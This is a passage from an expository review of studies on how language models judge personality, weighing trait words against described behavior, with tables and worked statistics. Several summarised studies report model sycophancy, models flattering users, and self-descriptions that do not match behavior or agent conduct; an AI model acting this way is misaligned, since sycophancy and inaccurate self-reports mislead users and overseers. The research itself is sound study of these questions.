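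One reason for adding names was that Qwen often did not act out an unpleasant trait when the instruction used trait words alone. Those instructions produced too few usable responses for the harmful pole on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, while instructions with both names and trait words produced enough on all 54. The comparison on 220 traits therefore leaves out some of the traits that Qwen was least likely to display.

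The .775 may be somewhat inflated, because the names came from the same ratings that served as the human standard. For each pole, the researchers picked the five characters that volunteers had rated closest to it, so traits that go together in the ratings will often share characters. The 877 characters filled up to 3,850 places, so each appeared about four times on average. If one character stands for both "kind" and "forgiving," the two vectors may be similar partly because Qwen was imitating the same person both times. This is an inference from the design, and the size of the effect is unknown, but the possibility makes .635 the safer estimate of what Qwen has learned about the trait words themselves.

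### Where the knowledge comes from

Some of what models know about trait words may come from personality questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory. When given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models produced text that was on average no more similar to the real item (.31) than a short definition of the trait was (.32). So most models had not memorized the items in order.

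The models did better when the researchers hid only the key word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved." They recovered the exact word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. That is hard to explain without memory when the rest of the sentence has so few clues, though other items may be easier to guess. Both signs of memory were stronger in some models than in others. Han and colleagues found more contamination overall for the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on values than for the other two questionnaires. They think this is probably because the first two are easier to find online and more common in research on language models.

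Nearly all the models could match an item to the trait it measures. Their average score was .94, where 1 is perfect and guessing on a Big Five questionnaire would give about .20. This is weak evidence of memorization, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could work out that "is talkative" belongs under extraversion. It does show that a judge can connect an item's wording to the trait it is supposed to score.

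Models probably learn only a small part of what they know about trait words from questionnaires. DeBERTa's training text included Wikipedia, about 11,000 books and a large amount of web text. When Cutler and Condon compared 18 models, one trained on 850 million tweets reproduced the three main human dimensions almost as well as the best models, while one trained on health records did poorly. The models differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a model can learn much of this structure from ordinary talk about people. DeBERTa's web text almost certainly also included popular descriptions of personality types. Neither study traced what a model had learned to particular documents, so it is unknown how much these descriptions contribute.

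Qwen's match of .707 from names alone suggests that it had a further source of information. To act like Petyr Baelish without being told that he is cunning, Qwen must have learned something about him, presumably from scripts, plot summaries and fan discussions. Many such texts describe characters in trait words, so Qwen may have drawn on those words indirectly even when the prompt gave only a name.

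### From trait words to dialogue

A model that knows which traits go together may still be unable to detect a trait in someone's behavior. For example, it could have learned that organized people tend to be reliable and still fail to notice that Marcus's message is organized. It could also read the word "organized" in Dana's message and infer that she is thorough and dependable. Its knowledge of trait words would then make it overweight that word even more.

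Geng and colleagues partly tested the missing step. They took 256 characters whose names they had not used to build the vectors, and collected at least 300 words of each character's lines from the quotation website Wikiquote. They gave these lines to Qwen, averaged its activations and correlated the result with each trait vector. A high correlation with the cold–warm vector, for example, places the speaker toward the warm end. The correlations formed a personality profile for each character, which they compared with the volunteers' ratings.

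The median correlation between the two profiles was .33 across all 385 traits and .40 across the 195 traits on which Qwen's map had agreed best with the human one. About 95% of the characters had a positive correlation on the full set of traits. The researchers checked that the lines contained almost no explicit trait words, so something else in how the characters talk must have moved Qwen's activations in the right direction.

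Many of the lines are famous, so Qwen may instead have recognized the speakers and drawn on what people write about them. A method that gave every speaker the same average profile could also correlate fairly well with the ratings if most characters are, say, more brave than cowardly. The significance test cannot rule out this second explanation, because it shuffled the trait labels, which also breaks up the average profile. Comparing each character's lines with the ratings of a different character would be a stricter check.

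The failures involve characters whose talk differs from their conduct. Little John, from the Robin Hood stories, speaks bluntly, and the method rated his lines as cold, although the volunteers saw him as a warm companion. It rated Denny Crane, a lawyer in decline in *Boston Legal*, as focused and precise because he talks with confidence, while the volunteers thought him absent-minded. Geng and colleagues conclude that their method picks up the persona a character's words present. Like Dana, Crane sounds more competent than he is, but he does so without naming a trait.

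The test also measured activations, not scores. A prompted judge might fail to use helpful information in its activations, or might give more weight to an explicit self-description when one is available. Geng and colleagues note that they did not test whether Qwen uses the structure they found when it answers.

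## When questionnaire answers and behavior come apart

Researchers often have language models fill in personality questionnaires about themselves, and some have compared the answers with how the models behave. These comparisons are only indirect evidence of how well models judge personality, because a judge scores someone else's text rather than describing itself. But both tasks require a model to connect trait words with behavior. If models describe themselves fluently in trait words but don't behave that way, fluency with those words is poor evidence that a judge can recognize a trait in what an author does.

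### How an item gives away its trait

The Big Five Inventory includes the item "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature." The word "forgiving" shows that the item measures agreeableness, and agreeing is clearly the more attractive answer. A model can therefore identify the trait and give the answer that suits a helpful assistant, however it behaves. If it does this for every agreeableness item, its answers will be consistent with one another and it will appear to have a stable trait. Dana could likewise look organized on a questionnaire just by noticing which items are about being organized.

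Han and colleagues showed in their study of contamination that models can match items to traits. They also found evidence that models can adjust their answers to reach a particular score. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire answers correspond to how models respond to ordinary requests. They gave eight open models two questionnaires on the Big Five and two on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power.

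To measure behavior, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. A response counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues computed how likely each model was to write each response, then averaged the log-probabilities of all the responses linked to a trait. This gave each model a behavioral profile to compare with its questionnaire answers.

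They compared the profiles by rank. If a model rates itself more agreeable than extraverted, it should also favor agreeable responses over extraverted ones. Without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of traits and d is the difference between a trait's two ranks. With five traits, swapping two neighbors gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = .90.

| Profiles compared | Values | Big Five |
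|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and response probabilities | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and response probabilities | .28 | .11 |

The top row is a demanding standard because the short Big Five questionnaire is a shortened version of the long one, so the two should agree. Rankings of only five traits are also erratic. The correlation between the long questionnaire and the response probabilities ranged from −.50 in two models to .90 in another. Still, the difference between the top row and the others was statistically significant for both values and traits, and it remained when the researchers corrected for response length, since long responses are usually less probable than short ones.

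The consistency among items disappeared too. On the long Big Five questionnaire, knowing which trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with about 9% by chance. In the response probabilities, it explained no more than chance. Some of this contrast comes from the responses themselves. When Song and colleagues scored the same responses by how much people identified with them, the values explained only 8% of the variation, though this was significantly more than chance. The responses therefore have some structure that the models' probabilities lack, but far less than questionnaire items have.

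### Hiding the trait word

To test the mechanism directly, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items on the two long questionnaires so that the trait was harder to spot. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say." The models' ability to recognize the trait behind a Big Five item fell from .85 to .68, where 1 is perfect. The share of variation that the traits explained fell in all eight models, from an overall 49% to 24%. For values, it fell less, from 53% to 43%, and in only five models. On average, the rewritten questionnaires also agreed better with the response probabilities.

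This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models' answers more consistent, but rewriting the items changed more than how obvious the wording was. Outlasting everyone else in a conversation is more extreme and specific than being talkative, and a talkative person could truthfully deny it. People's answers might become less consistent on the new items too.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The share of variation that the values explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten ones. However, the sample was small, and the Big Five results showed no consistent pattern.

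Demographic roles produced a similar contrast. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, say, a young person or a right-wing person, the answers to the long values questionnaire shifted in roughly the way real groups differ. The average similarity to the human differences was .60 for the questionnaire answers, where 1 means exactly the same direction, and −.03 for the response probabilities. The models apparently reproduced how such people describe their values, but this didn't carry over to the responses they favored.

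### Coherent self-ratings and laboratory tasks

Models can rate themselves coherently on traits well beyond those in a standard questionnaire. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as obedient and rebellious, with a separate prompt for each pair. The self-ratings of closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined traits in much the same way as people's ratings of fictional characters do. One of the characters these models most resembled was Data, the android in *Star Trek*. Open models gave noisier and more contradictory self-ratings.

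Prama and colleagues compare these flattering self-descriptions with the models' known failures. The models claim to be precise but invent facts, their kindness can amount to telling users what they want to hear, and their failures as agents conflict with their claims of obedience. So a model can describe itself coherently and still have serious lapses. But a list of failures doesn't show how precise or obedient the models usually are, just as one lost document wouldn't show that a person is disorganized.

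A better test measures self-ratings and behavior in the same models and checks whether they go together. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did this with 12 instruction-tuned models. (This is a different Han from the one who studied contamination.) The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology:

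- In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- In a test of implicit bias, it matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad."
- To measure honesty, the researchers asked factual questions and had the model state its confidence twice. They checked the first figure against its accuracy and the second figure against the first.
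- To measure sycophancy, they gave it moral dilemmas with no correct answer, then repeated each one with a conflicting opinion from the user.

Research on people suggested which direction most of the links between self-rated traits and task behavior should go. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the models' links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the human direction, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3-235B did best, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, and was the only model clearly above chance.

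The researchers also gave models personas made from trait keywords. An agreeable persona strongly raised self-rated agreeableness under all three ways of writing the prompt, but its effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent. We would expect this if trait words in a prompt mainly affect answers to questions that contain trait words. However, changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is a debatable sign of agreeableness, since a kind person can hold firm.

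Another weakness of the main analysis is that it looked for links between self-ratings and behavior within each model, across runs with different prompts and amounts of randomness. Instruction-tuned models give fairly stable self-ratings, so there was little variation to compare with behavior. It is a bit like asking whether Marcus sends more reminders on days when he rates his own tidiness 4.6 than on days when he rates it 4.5.

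### Are the Big Five too broad?

People's scores on broad traits also predict specific acts weakly, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, therefore tried items about the specific behavior in each task. Instead of "I see myself as someone who is cautious," an item might be "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behavior at about .47.

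When 11 models answered such specific items and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between their answers and behavior averaged .40 across the card game, honesty and sycophancy tasks. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on these tasks. On implicit bias, the correlation with the specific items was −.59, so a model gave more stereotyped answers in the runs where it declared a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a mismatch on this task because people's stated attitudes often differ from their implicit ones, and they excluded it from the .40 average.

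A model's self-report can therefore predict its behavior, at least when the question is narrow and the answer is still in the conversation. When the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link held for honesty and implicit bias but weakened sharply for sycophancy. For sycophancy at least, the earlier match probably came from the model staying consistent with what it had just written. The follow-up also makes the first study's results less surprising, since its Big Five scores would probably have predicted little even in people. That wouldn't explain why the significant links went in the wrong direction almost half the time.

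### Choosing and advising

Card games are far from what most people use language models for. For *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 everyday scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, such as organization and financial risk. Each scenario contrasts two sensible ways to act, so neither is obviously the good answer. For organization, a model might sort everything into fixed categories first or start with a loose arrangement and adapt it. In some scenarios the model says what it would do, in some it gives advice, and in others it carries out a task.

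The researchers converted questionnaire scores to percentages and compared them with how often each model chose the matching option. The gap averaged 22.7 percentage points. It was at least 25 points for 34.4% of the combinations of model and pattern, and at least 40 points for 20%.

These figures are hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. An answer of 4 on a five-point scale converts to 75%. A model that answers 4 on every item about organization, and then always picks the organized option, has a gap of 25 points without contradicting itself. An average gap also doesn't show whether the models that rate themselves as more organized make more organized choices.

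Models' choices were very stable within one kind of scenario. When Liu and colleagues split the scenarios in half, a model's profiles from the two halves correlated at .93. But its profile when choosing for itself correlated at only .63 on average with its profile when working on tasks. For a typical pattern, the rate of one choice varied by 23.4 points across four kinds of scenario. This may explain some of the gap between self-report and behavior, since a questionnaire gives one score for conduct that depends on the setting.

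The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often rated themselves as more prone to this than their choices indicated. A bias toward desirable answers would produce the opposite result, so it can't be the whole explanation. Models also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which may have contributed.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found the reverse for advice. They turned questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 dilemmas, and kept only those that three people agreed were faithful to the original item. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human respondents preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

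For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which people were divided. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not rank higher on that trait in their advice. This comparison is fairer than most because the researchers rewrote the questionnaire items to be about giving advice ("I recommend that...") and built the dilemmas from them. But they also told models to commit to one option, so the results don't show how often models would otherwise have hedged or recommended both.

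The two studies used different models and different ideas of impulsiveness, so both results could be right. But together they suggest that self-reports aren't wrong in one predictable direction, so a researcher couldn't correct them by, say, subtracting a fixed amount for flattery.

### Agents at work

A model that chooses an action in a scenario is still only writing about what to do. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 published records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. They analyzed a sample of 27,803 records covering 80 models. Their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), starts with 318 measurements of what agents do and how they write. It keeps the 79 that are stable, hold across tasks and distinguish models, and reduces these to six factors.

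| Factor | Source | What a model with a high score does |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | Labeled acts | States its next move at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Labeled acts | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting |
| Talkative | Word counts | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Word counts | Uses words such as "we," "you," "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Word counts | Narrates its checking, with remarks such as "Great, I can see" |
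| Absolutist | Word counts | Uses many words such as "not," "never" and "always" |

Zhao and colleagues expected self-rated extraversion to correlate with the energetic factor, agreeableness with the responsible factor, and conscientiousness with the planful and deliberate factors. Extraversion correlated only .07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness .12 with the planful factor. Agreeableness correlated negatively with the responsible factor, at −.20. None of these correlations was statistically significant. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite a typical correlation of about .30 between people's self-rated traits and matching behavior, which is higher than the .20 that Kocielnik and colleagues give.

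The names of the factors make these results look more damaging than they are. Four of the six factors come from word counts, so the figure of .07 compares answers about being outgoing with a habit of writing things like "Great." A model could rarely write such things and still be quick to take the initiative. The comparison with the planful factor is more informative because it uses labeled acts, but even there a model scores high by announcing its plans. A model that plans once at the start and then runs a long batch of commands scores low, though if Marcus worked that way, his colleagues might still call him organized.

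The number of models also limits what the study can establish. The published p-values imply that the correlations cover about 65 models. With that many, a correlation of .07 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.18 to .31, which just includes the human figure of .30. The correlations between all the factors and Big Five traits averaged .11 in absolute size, and unrelated scores would average about .10. So the study found no sign that self-ratings predict how agents work, but a link as strong as the one in humans remains possible for extraversion and conscientiousness. The difficulty of predicting a single act can't explain the weak results, because A-B-D averages over many runs.

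### From describing oneself to judging others

Much of this would not carry over to a judge. A judge isn't describing itself, so it has no reason to make itself look good, although it might still be generous to authors. It also doesn't have to perform the behavior it scores. Dana may be bad at running an office move and still recognize that Marcus is good at it. Similarly, a model that gives impulsive advice might be an excellent judge of impulsiveness in others. We therefore can't use a gap of 22.7 points, or a correlation of .07, to estimate how often judges are wrong.

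The ease with which models recognize a trait from its name could carry over. "I am a very organized person" is nearly a questionnaire item, so a judge should easily connect it with conscientiousness. Marcus's message is more like the responses in the study by Song and colleagues, which express a trait without naming it. Song and colleagues gave seven models a definition of each trait or value and asked whether a given text measured it. For questionnaire items, the models' average scores were between .69 and .83, where 1 is perfect. For responses to real queries, the average was .09, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

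The correct answers were not clearly visible in the text, which makes that result less alarming. A response counted as agreeable because agreeable people identified with it. A reader might see nothing especially agreeable in, for example, advice about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing, so human readers might do almost as badly on this test.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that assistants do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. This answers the objection that human traits don't suit language models. The 25 models rated themselves on five factors, and 151 people and three judge models rated their responses to everyday prompts. The models' self-ratings correlated only .09 on average with people's ratings.

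On responsiveness, a factor that covers adapting to users and engaging with them, self-ratings correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The judges and the people agreed fairly well, at .59. If all three sets of ratings reflected one common quality and nothing else, self-ratings and people's ratings should correlate at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The shortfall suggests that judges and self-describing models share something that people don't, perhaps an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link. With only 25 models, the shortfall could still be due to chance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

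There is also evidence that models can recognize trait behavior across different wordings. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, examined the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it read pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation. One internal feature was active for 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and only 31 of 500 unconscientious ones. After the researchers rewrote the texts with different words and sentence structures, the counts were 349 and 20. The equivalent feature for neuroticism became much less selective after the rewrite, so wording still mattered for some traits. As with Qwen's activations, a feature like this may not affect the scores a judge gives.

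## Experiments that change the words a judge sees

A direct way to test what affects a judge's scores is to change a text and have the judge score it again. If the judge rates Dana's message lower after the word "organized" is removed, the word had an effect, whatever the model's internal activity looks like. Researchers have hidden words and passages from judges and have also reworded the judges' instructions.

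### Hiding what people write about

In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested how well judges do when they see only some of an author's words. They used three kinds of text.

| Text | Number | Average length | What people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2,468 | 672 words | Whatever came to mind during a fixed period |
| Student introductions | 226 | 89 words | A forum post introducing themselves to an online course |
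| Facebook statuses | 164 | 17 words | One status update per person |

All the writers had also answered a Big Five questionnaire, which labeled each of them high or low on every trait. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) read the texts and guessed the labels. The "correct" answers are therefore self-reports. One prompt asked only for the labels, and another told the model to go only by "writing style, word choice, and language patterns" and to explain its answers. Neither prompt defined the traits.

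Harbison and Goel then used content masking, which replaces chosen classes of words with a blank, to test whether a judge's scores hold up without them. Their mask keeps punctuation, emoji, function words such as "I," "with," "not" and "very," and words from selected lists related to emotion and styles of thinking. It replaces all other words, including numbers, with underscores and merges neighboring underscores into one. In one essay, "put into these stupid situations" becomes "_ into these stupid _". The mask keeps about 70% of the words in an average essay, compared with about 60% in the introductions and statuses.

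The mask is meant to remove topics and personal details, such as jobs, hobbies and places, and leave the author's style and feelings. If a judge's labels still match the questionnaires, the remaining words must be enough to produce that match.

### Correlation and kappa

Harbison and Goel report two measures of how well the judge's labels match the questionnaires, and the two can differ considerably. In an invented example, people who are truly high on a trait wrote 50 of 100 texts.

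| | Judge says high | Judge says low |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high | 48 | 2 |
| Truly low | 42 | 8 |

To compute a correlation, we count "high" as 1 and "low" as 0. For a table with two rows and two columns, this gives

r = (48 × 8 − 42 × 2) / √(50 × 50 × 90 × 10) = 300 / 1,500 = .20.

Kappa measures chance-corrected agreement, which is the agreement beyond what the two sets of labels would produce by chance. The judge is right about 56 texts, so the observed agreement is .56. A judge that called 90 texts high at random would be right about half the time, because .5 × .9 + .5 × .1 = .50. Then

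κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (.56 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .12.

The correlation is higher than kappa because the judge's rare "low" labels are informative. Eight of the ten people it calls low really are low, compared with 42 of the 90 it calls high. But the judge calls far too many people high, and this lowers kappa more than it lowers the correlation. Even if all ten "low" labels were right, kappa would be only .20 and the correlation .33.

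When half the authors are truly high, the two measures are related by

κ / r = 2√(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of texts that the judge calls high. In the example q is .9, so the ratio is .6, which matches .12 / .20. We can therefore use published values of kappa and correlation to work out roughly how lopsided a judge's labels were.

### Essays, introductions and statuses

For the full set of essays, Harbison and Goel used GPT-5.4-mini with the prompt about writing style. About half the authors were high on each trait.

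| Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked | Kappa, full text | Kappa, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .168 | .158 | .124 | .145 |
| Conscientiousness | .220 | .121 | .220 | .119 |
| Extraversion | .187 | .147 | .187 | .144 |
| Agreeableness | .151 | .150 | .135 | .136 |
| Neuroticism | .115 | .083 | .044 | .026 |

All these correlations are statistically significant but small. A kappa of .220 means the judge labeled about 61% of the authors correctly for conscientiousness, compared with 50% for guessing. After masking, it labeled about 56% correctly, like the judge in the invented example. With this many essays, two correlations could differ by up to about .06 by chance, so the drop for conscientiousness is probably real, but the drop for extraversion may not be. The correlation for agreeableness hardly changed.

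The figures for openness show why it helps to have both measures. Masking slightly lowered the correlation but raised kappa. By the formula above, GPT-5.4-mini gave about 84% of the full essays the same label for openness, but about 70% of the masked ones. Kappa probably rose because the labels became more balanced, and Harbison and Goel also doubt that masking made the judge better at recognizing openness. By the same formula, the model gave about 96% of the full essays the same label for neuroticism.

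All five models also labeled a sample of 226 essays under both prompts, giving ten conditions. The correlation for conscientiousness was significant in four conditions with the full text and one with the masked text. For agreeableness, the count fell only from eight to seven. These counts are crude, since a small change in a correlation can move it across the significance threshold, but they fit the pattern in the full set.

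In the student introductions, extraversion was the only trait detectable in most conditions. Its correlation was significant in seven of the ten conditions before masking and in two afterward. Kappa fell by a median of .093, and for GPT-4o-mini with the prompt about style, it fell from .173 to .058. All ten conditions used the same 226 posts, so their results are not independent. The posts could reveal little about openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, because between 84% and 90% of the students counted as high on each.

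The Facebook results are too weak to interpret. Before masking, only four of 50 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The masked comparison covers only GPT-4o, which had shown the clearest associations, and none of those associations remained significant. Kappa for neuroticism fell from .183 to −.056 under the simpler prompt. But results chosen for being high tend to be lower when measured again, even if nothing has changed. The masked statuses also had only about ten words each, and about two of those came from the lists for emotion and thinking.

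### What the mask takes away

The mask deletes descriptions of acts along with many trait words, so a fall in agreement can't show whether the judge had been using the acts or the trait words. Marcus's last sentence would become roughly "_, I still don't _, so I'll _ you at _." The mask would remove the late parking list, the phone call and the time, and with them nearly all the evidence that he is organized. Dana's claim would become "I am a very _" or, if "organized" is on one of the lists, "I am a very organized _."

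The difference between conscientiousness and agreeableness has the same problem. If a judge relies mainly on trait words, agreement should fall for conscientiousness and hold up for agreeableness, because the mask is more likely to keep words such as "loving" than words such as "punctual." A judge that relies mainly on behavior should show the same pattern, because describing an assignment finished early takes nouns and verbs that the mask deletes, while an author can be warm or rude in words that it keeps.

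To know which trait words survive, we would need to look each one up in two collections of word lists. One is Empath, a tool that sorts words into ready-made categories. Harbison and Goel kept its categories for warmth, sympathy, timidity, nervousness, irritability and order, among others. The category names suggest that words like "warm," "timid" and "nervous" survive. "Order" could cover tidiness or commands, so we can't tell from the name whether "organized" survives. Harbison and Goel left out politeness, dominant personality, achievement and friends, which are also categories in *empath client*, the software for using Empath.

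Harbison and Goel also kept words missing from the chosen Empath categories if the second collection, *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (Mohammad and Turney, 2011), labels them positive or negative. For that collection, crowdworkers recorded which English words people associate with eight emotions and with positive or negative feeling. This rule probably keeps many trait words, because most of them praise or criticize, as the German ratings by Leistner and colleagues suggest.

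In one published example, the mask works against the distinction we need, because a judge reading the masked essay still sees some of the writer's self-evaluation but little of the writer's conduct. The original essay includes "I'm not saying that I'm perfect," and the masked version keeps "I'm perfect," along with "happy" and "stupid." Most of the verbs and nouns that described how the writer lives are gone. The separation isn't clean, though, since "learned" remains and describes something the writer did.

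The student introductions give a small hint that behavior matters. A template asked students for their hobbies and an interesting fact, and one student wrote about playing sports and spending time with friends and family. Harbison and Goel suggest that extraversion was easier to detect here because students tend to describe social activities when they introduce themselves. If so, the mask lowered agreement partly by deleting what students said they did. But masking a sentence like "I'm outgoing and love meeting people" removes both a trait word and an activity, so their effects are hard to separate.

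The mask also shortens the texts and fills them with underscores, which models rarely encounter in prose. Harbison and Goel accept that this may affect the results. Masking the same number of words at random would show how much of the drop comes from damage to the text. Masking only trait adjectives, then only descriptions of acts, would come closer to separating the effects of trait words and trait behavior. A crossed test, which varies the two independently in otherwise matched texts, would separate them more cleanly.

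### A judge can rely on words that don't help it

Agreement with a questionnaire also doesn't measure how much a judge relies on a cue. The first rater in the earlier lens-model example relied more on self-descriptions than on deadlines, but hiding the self-descriptions would lower that rater's accuracy by only .05. A judge that relied heavily on a useless cue would lose no accuracy without it.

In LEX-EC, self-descriptions may be fairly valid cues, since the correct labels are also self-reports. But if a judge agrees with those labels about as often after words are removed, that doesn't show it had ignored the words. To measure reliance, we need to know how much the judge's own labels changed.

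Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, provide that information for a different kind of deletion. They removed whole passages instead of individual words, in three steps:

1. They asked a model what would count as evidence of a trait in a text, and saved its answers as criteria.
2. They gave the model an author's text and had it mark every passage that met a criterion.
3. They deleted the marked passages and asked the model to judge the author from what was left.

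If a model uses the marked passages as evidence for a trait, it should rate more people low on that trait once those passages are removed. Bhandarkar and colleagues tested five models on the essay collection that Harbison and Goel used. GPT-4o's results are the most striking. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the original essays and the second is for the essays without the marked passages.

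| Trait | Low authors correctly labeled | High authors correctly labeled | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 20% → 75% | 89% → 46% | 55% → 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 49% → 93% | 71% → 15% | 60% → 54% |
| Extraversion | 50% → 82% | 67% → 30% | 59% → 55% |
| Agreeableness | 41% → 65% | 75% → 50% | 59% → 57% |
| Neuroticism | 12% → 31% | 94% → 83% | 53% → 57% |

GPT-4o's average accuracy was 57% with or without the marked passages, but its labels changed greatly. It called about 61% of the writers high on conscientiousness when it read the full essays, and only about 11% when the passages were removed. It became much better at recognizing writers low on the trait and much worse at recognizing writers high on it, and the two changes mostly canceled out.

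Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that models' scores may depend little on the relevant content. That is a reasonable reading for some models other than GPT-4o. Mistral rated more people high on conscientiousness after the researchers removed the passages that were supposed to show it. The models also changed 20–40% of their decisions when the researchers varied details such as the wording of the prompt. But GPT-4o's labels moved consistently in the expected direction, and by too much for random changes to be a likely explanation. It seems to have relied heavily on the marked passages, but these were poor evidence of how the writers had answered the questionnaire.

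GPT-4o might also call people low simply because less text remains. Deleting unmarked passages of the same length would test this.

The marked passages don't show whether a model is responding to trait words or trait behavior either. A model looking for evidence of organization could mark both Dana's sentence and every sentence in Marcus's message. Two passages printed by Bhandarkar and colleagues do at least show that models look beyond exact trait words. In one, an author describes a calling to help young people avoid eating disorders. ChatGPT marked this as grandiosity, an inflated sense of one's own importance, though most readers would probably see a wish to help. In the other, an author describes feeling a father's pain. ChatGPT marked this under "lack of empathy," even though its explanation said the author was empathetic.

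### Trait descriptions in the instructions

Trait words can also influence a judge through its instructions. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of prompt with five models, including GPT-4, on essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. The simple prompt named a trait and asked whether the text expressed it (1 for yes, 0 for no). The enriched prompt added general descriptions of the trait, positive and negative cues from a questionnaire inventory, and Goldberg's lists of trait adjectives.

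With the enriched prompt, the models gave fewer invalid answers and often used the two labels more evenly. But the added material also biased them toward labeling a trait as present, and no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable.

A long list of cues could cause this bias by giving a model more chances to find a match. Suppose, with invented figures, that each cue has a 5% chance of seeming to match a text whose author lacks the trait, and that the matches are independent. With five cues, the chance of at least one false match is

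1 − .95⁵ = 23%.

With 30 cues, the chance of at least one match is 79%. A model that answers yes after any match would find the trait in most of these texts. The prompt also includes negative cues, but they would correct the bias only if the model gave them enough weight.

This is only one possible explanation, because Di Cursi and colleagues added descriptions, questionnaire cues and adjectives together, so their comparison can't show which of these had the effect. In an earlier experiment that they review, Ganesan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 textbook descriptions, word lists or questionnaire items in separate prompts. GPT-3 sometimes matched or beat a conventional statistical model, but only with the questionnaire items, and it still favored desirable labels, such as high openness and low neuroticism. Adjectives may therefore help a judge less than full statements do, although GPT-3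 is now a very old model.

Neither experiment tested whether a judge gives more weight to a trait word in a text when the same word appears in the judge's instructions. A higher rate of "present" answers with an enriched prompt could mean that the judge detected that Marcus sets deadlines, or just that it had more words to match with Dana's claim.

Even the simple prompt could lead a judge to count trait words, because its instruction is to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person." Dana's message is partly about being organized, so a judge that follows this instruction literally could mark the trait as present without concluding that Dana is organized.

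### The reasons judges give

Researchers can also ask a judge to explain its labels. Harbison and Goel asked GPT-4o-mini to explain its extraversion labels for the 226 student introductions. They compared an ordinary request for reasons with the prompt that told the model to use only style, word choice and language patterns. One person sorted the explanations by whether they cited language, the author's topics and background, or both.

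The share of explanations that cited only language rose from 50.0% under the ordinary prompt to 67.7% under the linguistic prompt. The share that mentioned topics or background fell from 50.0% to 31.9%.

The prompt asked for linguistic reasons, and a model can supply them for a label it would have given anyway, so a change in the reasons doesn't prove a change in what drove the labels. Neither prompt consistently produced labels that matched the questionnaires better across the models. Under the ordinary prompt, about half of the explanations cited only language, both for correct labels (68 of 135) and for incorrect ones (45 of 91).

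Another reason for caution is that the response form puts the label before the justification. A model writes from beginning to end, so if it fills in the form in order, the written explanation can't have influenced the label. Putting the reasons first would allow them to affect the label, but they could still leave out something that mattered. A judge might write that Dana seems reliable and reassuring without mentioning that her use of the word "organized" had raised the score.

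The categories are also hard to apply. One explanation that counted as linguistic was that a post had no "social or outgoing language" and focused on academic interests, but that seems to be at least partly about the topic. Even a purely linguistic explanation wouldn't answer our question, because describing oneself as "outgoing" is a word choice. A judge that followed the linguistic prompt could therefore give trait words more weight than before.

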